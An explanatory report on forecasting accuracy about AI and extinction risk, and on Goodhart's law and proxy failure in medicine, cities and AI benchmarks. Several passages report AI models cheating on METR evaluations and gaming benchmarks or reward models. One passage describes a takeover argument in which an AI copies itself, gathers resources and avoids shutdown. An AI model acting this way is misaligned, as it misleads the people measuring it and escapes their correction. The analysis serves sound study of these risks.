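By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant.

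Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and in a mathematics contest.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
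| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four. If the outcomes were independent, someone who initially trusted the groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which comes from multiplying each group's four probabilities together and taking the ratio. But better models tend to score higher on every benchmark at once. If the four results count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

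Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less accurate on climate technology but more accurate in the other field. Similar overall scores can therefore hide differences between subjects, and a different mix of questions might have put either group ahead.

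The participants were more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly.

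This makes it hard to use the scores to judge views on extinction. A rule that always predicts no change gives extinction a probability of zero. It would score perfectly on that question every year until extinction happened, so a funder would learn nothing about the size of the risk from its record.

Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. A median cancels errors in opposite directions, but not an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

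### Comparing accuracy with opinion

The institute also compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than inaccurate ones, so a funder can't settle the disagreement by siding with whoever has the better record.

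Nobody yet knows who is right about 2100, so researchers could compare near-term accuracy only with people's opinions about the long term, not with their long-term accuracy. That comparison can't show that near-term skill is useless over longer periods.

We might also see a correlation of zero if skilled forecasters were closer to the truth but their estimates were no higher or lower on average. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 3%. Skilled forecasters say between 2% and 4%, half of the others say 1%, and the rest say 5%. If the skilled estimates also average 3%, skill has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though every skilled forecaster is closer to 3% than any of the others.

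If humanity survives to 2100, the no-change rule will still have the best score on extinction. Researchers will therefore have to average over many different long-range questions to measure long-range skill.

One quick measure in the tournament, skill at predicting other participants' answers, did correlate with lower estimates of risk. The fifth of AI experts who did best at this put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so their scores may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight.

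### How noise can hide a relationship

Luck in scores based on 38 questions can hide part of a link between skill and opinion, much as faulty memories of practice hours can hide part of the link with performance. Statisticians call this attenuation. It depends on the reliability of each measure, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from lasting differences and not from chance:

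observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of opinions)

Suppose more skilled forecasters really do tend to give lower estimates of extinction risk, with a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.3 and that each person's stated estimate captures their opinion perfectly. These are assumed figures, not measurements from the tournament. The researchers would then expect to see a correlation of

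0.3 × √(0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.16

If skill and opinion both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.3 means that the more skilled of two randomly chosen forecasters gives the lower estimate about 60% of the time. With a correlation of 0.16, the forecaster with the better score does so only about 55% of the time. The tournament had 169 people. By the usual standards, a study needs about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3 and nearly 300 to detect one of 0.16.

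Stated opinions are noisy too. In a survey of the public, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the wording probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. If the reliability of opinions were 0.7, the observed correlation in the example would fall to about 0.14. It could be lower still if the participants were all fairly skilled, since a correlation tends to shrink when people differ little.

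Noise would have reduced a true correlation of 0.8 to about 0.44, which a study of this size would almost certainly have detected. A strong, consistent tendency for skilled forecasters to be either worried or unworried therefore looks unlikely, though a modest one could have gone undetected. Finding near-zero correlations for several risks rather than one adds little evidence against a modest tendency, because people who worried about one risk usually worried about the rest.

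### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Researchers can test long-range judgement directly if someone recorded precise forecasts decades ago. Muehlhauser looked for such forecasts but found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 left "reliable" undefined. Others were precise, but nobody had kept the figures needed to check them. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent forecasting exercises had ever scored the forecasts.

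Muehlhauser also found few fair comparisons. A forecaster can be right about nearly everything by predicting only easy things, so researchers need to know how well a simple rule or a random guess would have done. For some forecasts, it is unclear what a random guess would be. One example is a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by its statistical comparison.

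In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists for probabilities over five, ten and 25 years. These forecasts are one of the better long-term records, and the last of them resolved in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the forecasts of which countries would become nuclear powers and which national borders would change. They chose these subjects because such changes are rare over 25 years, but not so rare that predicting them is hopeless.

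Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise hadn't improved the shorter forecasts. This is some of the best evidence that near-term results can indicate something about long-term accuracy, but it applies to subjects rather than individuals. A funder could use it to give nuclear specialists extra weight on nuclear questions, but not to choose between two such specialists. By the same reasoning, the AI experts' smaller errors in the 2022 tournament are a reason to listen to them about AI progress in 2040, but a weaker reason to accept their estimate of extinction risk, because extinction also depends on how people and governments respond.

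The experts' advantage depended on how history turned out. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the advantage grew. When they supposed a nuclear war had occurred, it disappeared. They acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that left forecasters little time to think, and they wrote that it was surprising to have found anything worth publishing.

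Their paper also describes a check on long-range judgement that needs no waiting. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4%

If a risk is 1% a year for 100 years, people who add up the yearly risks get a total of 100%, and people who average them get 1%. Someone who makes either mistake is reasoning badly about long periods, whatever their record on short questions. Combining the yearly risks correctly is weaker evidence of good long-term judgement, because the forecaster may still have started from the wrong yearly risk.

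### A panel that keeps forecasting

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. The institute asks them for new forecasts about AI roughly once a month. This should produce a longer record of near-term forecasts than the tournament did. Researchers can also see whether the experts change their long-range views after a surprise, which a tournament that collects forecasts only once can't show.

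Its early forecasts seem to repeat an error from 2022. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Experts who underestimate progress may still be right about the danger, but a funder who relies on their dates should allow for events happening sooner than forecast.

### What the 2030 results can settle

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. Researchers will then be able to check whether the people who did well on the first 38 questions also did well on forecasts made about eight years ahead. A clear link would be a reason to trust a short-term record as a guide to forecasts over similar periods. The institute hopes to extend the comparison to 2050.

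The groups also disagree on some of the 2030 questions. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work). Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Someone who starts out trusting the two groups equally should place 90% of their trust in the experts if it happens, but only 52% in the superforecasters if it doesn't. Either result would be evidence about when such systems will arrive, but only indirect evidence about whether they are dangerous.

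If no catastrophe happens by 2030, the forecasts of catastrophe itself will provide almost no evidence about which group to trust. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and superforecasters put it at 0.01%. If 2030 passes without one, an observer who began with equal trust in each group should raise their trust in the superforecasters only from 50% to 50.09%. Both groups expect most of the risk to come after 2030. If the risk continued at the rate superforecasters expect up to 2030, it would reach only about 0.1% by 2100, but they forecast 2.13%.

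Avital Morris and the institute report that on many of the short-range questions, people who were very worried about extinction expected the same results as people who weren't, so the answers to those questions can't show which group's long-term judgement to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find better questions by bringing together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. It reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Karger said in the interview that the two groups had started about 25 percentage points apart, and that the best question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one point.

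A surprising result could have a larger effect. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance that evaluators would conclude this by 2030.

Karger doesn't think the participants misunderstood one another, since they had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They gave similar chances of a disaster caused by AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed mainly about how soon it might come, and most of the period in dispute falls after 2030.

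## What happens to a proxy once people aim at it

Funders who can't tell whose long-range judgement to trust often rely on something they can measure, such as a puzzle score, a benchmark result or early data from a trial. This helps only while the measurement remains linked to the goal. Goodhart's law began in 1975 as the economist Charles Goodhart's warning about monetary policy. People now apply it to failures that work in quite different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

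### Four ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four kinds of Goodharting: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodharting happens when people use a noisy measure to choose among options. Suppose a foundation gives 100 applicants a set of physics puzzles and hires the top scorer. Scores depend on skill and luck, and the top scorer probably had plenty of both. She is still the best choice, but the foundation should expect less of her than her score suggests.

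Causal Goodharting happens when people raise a proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In a workshop, the best puzzle solvers might write the longest notes, because careful thinkers write more down. A trainer who then makes everyone fill two pages will get longer notes and the same reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI. If informative answers tend to be long, an automated scorer may learn to reward length, and a model trained on its scores will give longer answers that are no better. Garrabrant points out in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that this failure disappears if people only use the proxy to select. A trainer who picked the people with the longest notes would still get careful thinkers.

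In extremal Goodharting, a proxy that tracks the goal over its ordinary range stops tracking it at the extremes. Among researchers who publish one to five papers a year, paper count may be a fair guide to how much useful work they do. Someone who publishes 50 is probably doing something different, such as splitting each result into many papers. The post's own example is height in basketball. Height helps, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

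In adversarial Goodharting, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. Suppose a funder ranks forecasters by Brier score, where lower is better, and lets them choose their questions. A well-calibrated forecaster can expect a score of 0.24 on events she thinks are 60% likely, but about 0.01 on those she thinks are 99% likely. By forecasting only near-certain events, such as the sun rising, she can beat a rival who takes on useful questions.

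*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial kind is too broad to be much use and that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both points are reasonable, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that an adversary often works by causing one of the other failures. The four kinds are still useful for choosing a remedy.

### What a score of four is worth

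The regressional kind is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a proxy equals the goal plus noise, and that the goal and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and average zero. Then

expected goal = proxy score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of noise)

If the goal and the noise both have a variance of 1, a project with a proxy score of 4 has an expected goal value of 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2. If the noise has a variance of 4 instead, the expected goal value for the same score is only 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8.

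*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest kind of Goodharting to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. When every project's measure is equally noisy, the correction moves all the estimates closer to the average but leaves their order unchanged. When some measures are noisier than others, it can change the decision. A project that scores 3 on a more precise measure, with a noise variance of 1, has an expected value of 1.5, so it is a better choice than the project that scored 4 on the noisier one. But the funder has to know how noisy each measure is, and she usually learns this by comparing proxies with real outcomes.

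El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Even rare large errors favour the strong form if they are not rare enough.

To see why, suppose 99% of scores have a noise variance of 1, but something has gone wrong with the other 1%, so their noise variance is 100.

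| Proxy score | Expected goal if all scores are sound | Expected goal if 1% of scores are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

A sound measurement almost never gives a score of 6, so a 6 is about 91% likely to be faulty. Among 1,000 applicants, about three will score 6 or more, and nearly all of those scores will be faulty. A funder who always picks the top scorer will therefore usually pick someone close to average, and would have done better with an applicant who scored 4.

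### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

One of the clearest failures of a proxy comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, the heart often produces extra beats. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, these beats make the heart pump less blood and can turn into a much more dangerous rhythm. Drugs that suppressed them therefore seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. Its doctors chose patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress, then randomly gave them that drug or a placebo. The drugs had therefore succeeded by the early measure before the main comparison began. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final results for two of them, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). That is about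 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated. The organisers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

This looks like causal Goodharting, where a proxy can fail even if nobody cheats. The drugs removed a warning sign without removing the danger, and they must also have done harm in some other way, though the investigators didn't know how.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the trial's result too broadly, extending it to several other heart conditions without direct evidence. The trial had enrolled only people who had had a heart attack within the past two years. Even when a study measures the real outcome, its result may not apply to people outside the study.

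### Surrogates for survival in cancer

Cancer researchers have checked far more surrogates than heart researchers did before CAST. Two common ones are the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) and progression-free survival (the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies). Prasad, Kim and colleagues reviewed analyses of whether treatments that improve a surrogate also improve survival in *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*. Most of the analyses found little correlation, according to Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015). Links Medicus' *Association Between Surrogate End-points and Overall Survival in Oncology* (2019) quotes a later review that also found mostly low or modest correlations.

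Some surrogates are much better than others. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* examined 39 evaluations of surrogates in colorectal cancer. Disease-free survival typically accounted for 92% of the differences between trials in how treatment affected survival, compared with 55% for progression-free survival and 33% for the response rate. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) looked at 63 studies of 20 types of cancer. The link between tumour response and survival varied widely, with no clear pattern by type of cancer, so researchers can't easily predict where a surrogate will work.

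Often nobody has published a study of whether a proxy tracks the outcome it stands for. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* covers 73 approved uses of cancer drugs that had no documented survival benefit. For 35 of them, no published study had tested whether the surrogate correlated with survival. Among the other 38, the correlation was low for 21 and high for only ten.

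These figures don't show that aiming at the proxy broke the link, because the link may have been weak from the start. Regressional Goodharting alone would produce many disappointments. A company that tests many compounds and develops the ones that shrink tumours most is choosing by a noisy measure, so the compounds it picks will tend to look better in early results than they are.

### Two measures of AI ability in 2026

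AI developers aim at their measures much harder than drug companies do, because they can adjust a model and score it again within hours. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI released that February. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

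At least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, therefore had faulty tests. A model that scores 40% can still improve a lot by writing better code. If the faulty tests reject most correct answers, a model that scores 84% can improve mainly by giving the specific answers the tests expect, which is easier if it has seen them before. This is extremal Goodharting, because gains near the top of the scale no longer mainly reflect better code.

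Cheating can distort a score even more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR had already warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper estimate is unreliable regardless of the cheating.

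When people aim at a proxy, the case is closest to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which someone deliberately manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that its 2022 experiments probably didn't capture this form, because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate their scores deliberately, and that its results might break down once models were.

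### Why it happens in so many fields

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that all these cases share one process, which they call proxy failure. Their first example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to prevent plague by paying a reward for every dead rat. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Tailless rats were soon running through the city, perhaps because rat catchers had left them alive to breed. Some residents also farmed rats for the reward. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the population surged.

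John and his co-authors think proxies are almost unavoidable. Officials couldn't count the rats in the sewers, couldn't foresee everything people would do for a reward, and needed a single number to decide whom to pay. Pressure towards failure arises when doing well on the proxy has consequences and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. Higher stakes increase the pressure. They also expect more failures in more complex systems, which offer more ways to raise the proxy alone, but they say researchers have yet to test this rigorously.

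A proxy can fail without anyone trying to cheat. Addiction is an example. The brain uses dopamine as a rough signal of how valuable an action is, and many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain comes to overvalue taking them.

Pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it fail. Schools may inflate grades, for example, while better students still get higher grades than weaker ones. A proxy is also less likely to fail when the people who set it have to answer for the results. A company that rewards its staff for the wrong thing may lose money until it changes what it rewards or goes bankrupt. A foundation that works on extinction risk faces little of this discipline, because it can use a bad proxy for decades without anyone finding out.

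### When pursuing a proxy does harm

A proxy can fail and still leave people better off than before. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when it leaves them worse off. He builds on a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features of the world and the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. In this model, maximising the proxy eventually pushes every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible level.

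Suppose a university department cares about the quantity of its research, x, and its originality, y. The value of its work is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited time means that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The department does best when x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If it counts only papers, it will raise x to its maximum of about 4.25, and y will fall to zero. Whether this does harm depends on where the department started.

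| Starting point | Value at the start | Value after maximising x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | Slightly better |
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | Much worse |

Neth calls the condition for harm Actual Balance. It holds if the world already has some of a feature that the proxy leaves out, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. The department that starts at three and three meets this condition, but the one that starts at two and two doesn't. So aiming at a crude measure is riskier for an organisation that is already doing fairly well at things it can't measure.

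In the model, a department that maximised the whole value would end up with 6.64 units of value instead of 4.25. Finding out what originality is and how to measure it would therefore be worth up to about 2.4 units to the department.

Neth's results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins, so a department that raised its output slightly and then stopped might do no harm. The model also leaves out uncertainty and people who respond strategically.

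### Models too simple to show extinction

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine a far stronger claim, which they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law: virtually any stated goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true, but ask what kind of model could test one common argument for it.

The argument is that people can't specify exactly what they want, and that a powerful AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take apart its surroundings for resources. People depend on those surroundings, so they would eventually die. A powerful enough system could also get around any restriction, for example by copying itself, acting through people or dismantling whatever held it back.

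A useful model has to include each of these steps. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a debate about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle that debate, however accurate it is otherwise. Similarly, a model of extinction can't have a button labelled "harm", because the argument depends on how hard it is to define harm. The model needs an environment that the system can take apart, an outcome that represents extinction, and at least one way around the restrictions.

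Each requirement makes the model more complicated, but experts can prove things with it only if they can work out the near-optimal strategy for each goal. Existing models that are simple enough for this, such as some forms of poker, leave out most of what matters. The department above, for example, treats originality as a ready-made number and includes nobody who could object.

Kovarik and his colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. They considered only one argument, and a danger isn't more likely to exist just because it is hard to model. But their point limits what anyone can learn from a simple model, whether its result is alarming or reassuring. They add that a realistic environment could still be useful for experiments, even if nobody can prove anything about it.

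### Choosing a safeguard

No single precaution deals with all four kinds of failure. The evidence for the main ones also varies a great deal.

| Safeguard | Failure it mainly addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen test problems | Regressional, and adversarial while the problems stay secret | Experiments with AI agents |
| Several unlike proxies | Regressional | The same experiments, and work on the surrogate index |
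| Regular replacement | Extremal and adversarial | Mostly argument, with a bad result in Hanoi |
| Limited pressure | Extremal | Mostly theory |
| Outer-loop checks | All four, if the late outcome is visible | Medical trials |
| Training people without ranking or funding them by the proxy | Adversarial | Argument, and a related laboratory experiment |

A second test on unseen problems shows how much of a high score was luck. In the example with equal variances, an applicant who scores 4 on one set of puzzles can expect to score 2 on a fresh set, which is also her expected true ability. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore suggests choosing by one proxy and using a second, with independent errors, to estimate the true value. Chen and colleagues similarly checked their AI agents' improvements on hidden tests, and the improvements carried over except when the agents had worked on only one benchmark.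 But a fresh set of physics puzzles can't reveal that physics puzzles are the wrong test, and a set may not stay fresh for long, as SWE-bench Verified shows.

Using several proxies reduces noise if their errors are independent. With a noise variance of 4, a score of 4 on one measure implied a goal value of 0.8. An average score of 4 on four such measures implies 2, because averaging cuts the noise variance to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the implied value is only about 1.1. The proxies therefore need to differ. A funder learns more from a puzzle score, a forecasting record and a colleague's opinion than from three puzzle scores. As Neth points out, a set of proxies can still miss something that nobody knows how to measure.

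Replacing a proxy regularly gives people less time to learn how to exploit it. The officials in Hanoi replaced theirs, but paying for tails gave people a reason to keep rats alive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a changing proxy can lead to the best outcome if it always includes the features that currently matter most and least, while everything else stays constant. This requires knowing how much each feature matters at every stage. Neth replies that anyone who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy, though he still thinks changing proxies can sometimes help.

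A funder can limit the pressure by accepting a good score instead of the best one, for example by choosing at random from the top tenth of applicants. Suppose she has 1,000 applicants and 1% of the scores are faulty, as before. The top scorer's expected value is only about 0.2, while a random pick from the top 100 has an expected value of about 1.2, because only about four of those 100 scores are faulty. But if all the scores were sound, the top scorer would be worth about 2.3, so picking at random would lose nearly half the value. She has to decide how far to trust the extreme scores without being able to check them.

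Neth suggests an adaptive version, in which people pursue the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and look for a better one. They need to notice whether they are getting closer to the true goal, but they don't need to measure it exactly. This seems workable for a school that has started teaching to the test, but much less so for a funder trying to prevent extinction, who may not be able to tell whether the risk is rising or falling.

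Outer-loop checks compare the proxy with the late outcome. CAST shows how valuable they can be, but they work less well when people delay or weaken them. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a cancer drug early based on a surrogate, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that 34 of 102 confirmatory trials showed an effect on survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of the early approvals between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. In more than half of early approvals, the evidence of benefit in the later trial was another surrogate.

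Naci and colleagues also estimated what older Americans gained from early access to 90 new uses of cancer drugs. Of about 179,000 patients, 45% received a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. Early access still added about 76,000 years of life, more than two-thirds of them from three approvals. Acting on a surrogate that is often wrong can therefore be worthwhile, provided that someone eventually finds out which drugs work. Research on extinction can't meet that condition, so its outer loop can reach only intermediate results, such as earlier warnings of flu.

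The remaining safeguard is to use a proxy to train people without ranking or funding them by it. John and colleagues consider consequences necessary for proxy failure, and this safeguard removes the ones that other people impose. The simulated lemonade stand experiment supports the safeguard indirectly, since people explored more when their pay didn't depend on early results. But it didn't test whether puzzle scores stay informative when only the person training uses them.

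A trainee can also fool herself without any outside reward, as the example of addiction suggests. If she enjoys high scores, she may drift towards easy puzzles or the kinds she already knows how to solve. She could counter this by setting aside any type of puzzle once she usually gets it right, and by letting someone else choose the next one. Keeping her scores from her employer would also help, because if promotions depended on them, she would have a good reason to return to easy puzzles.
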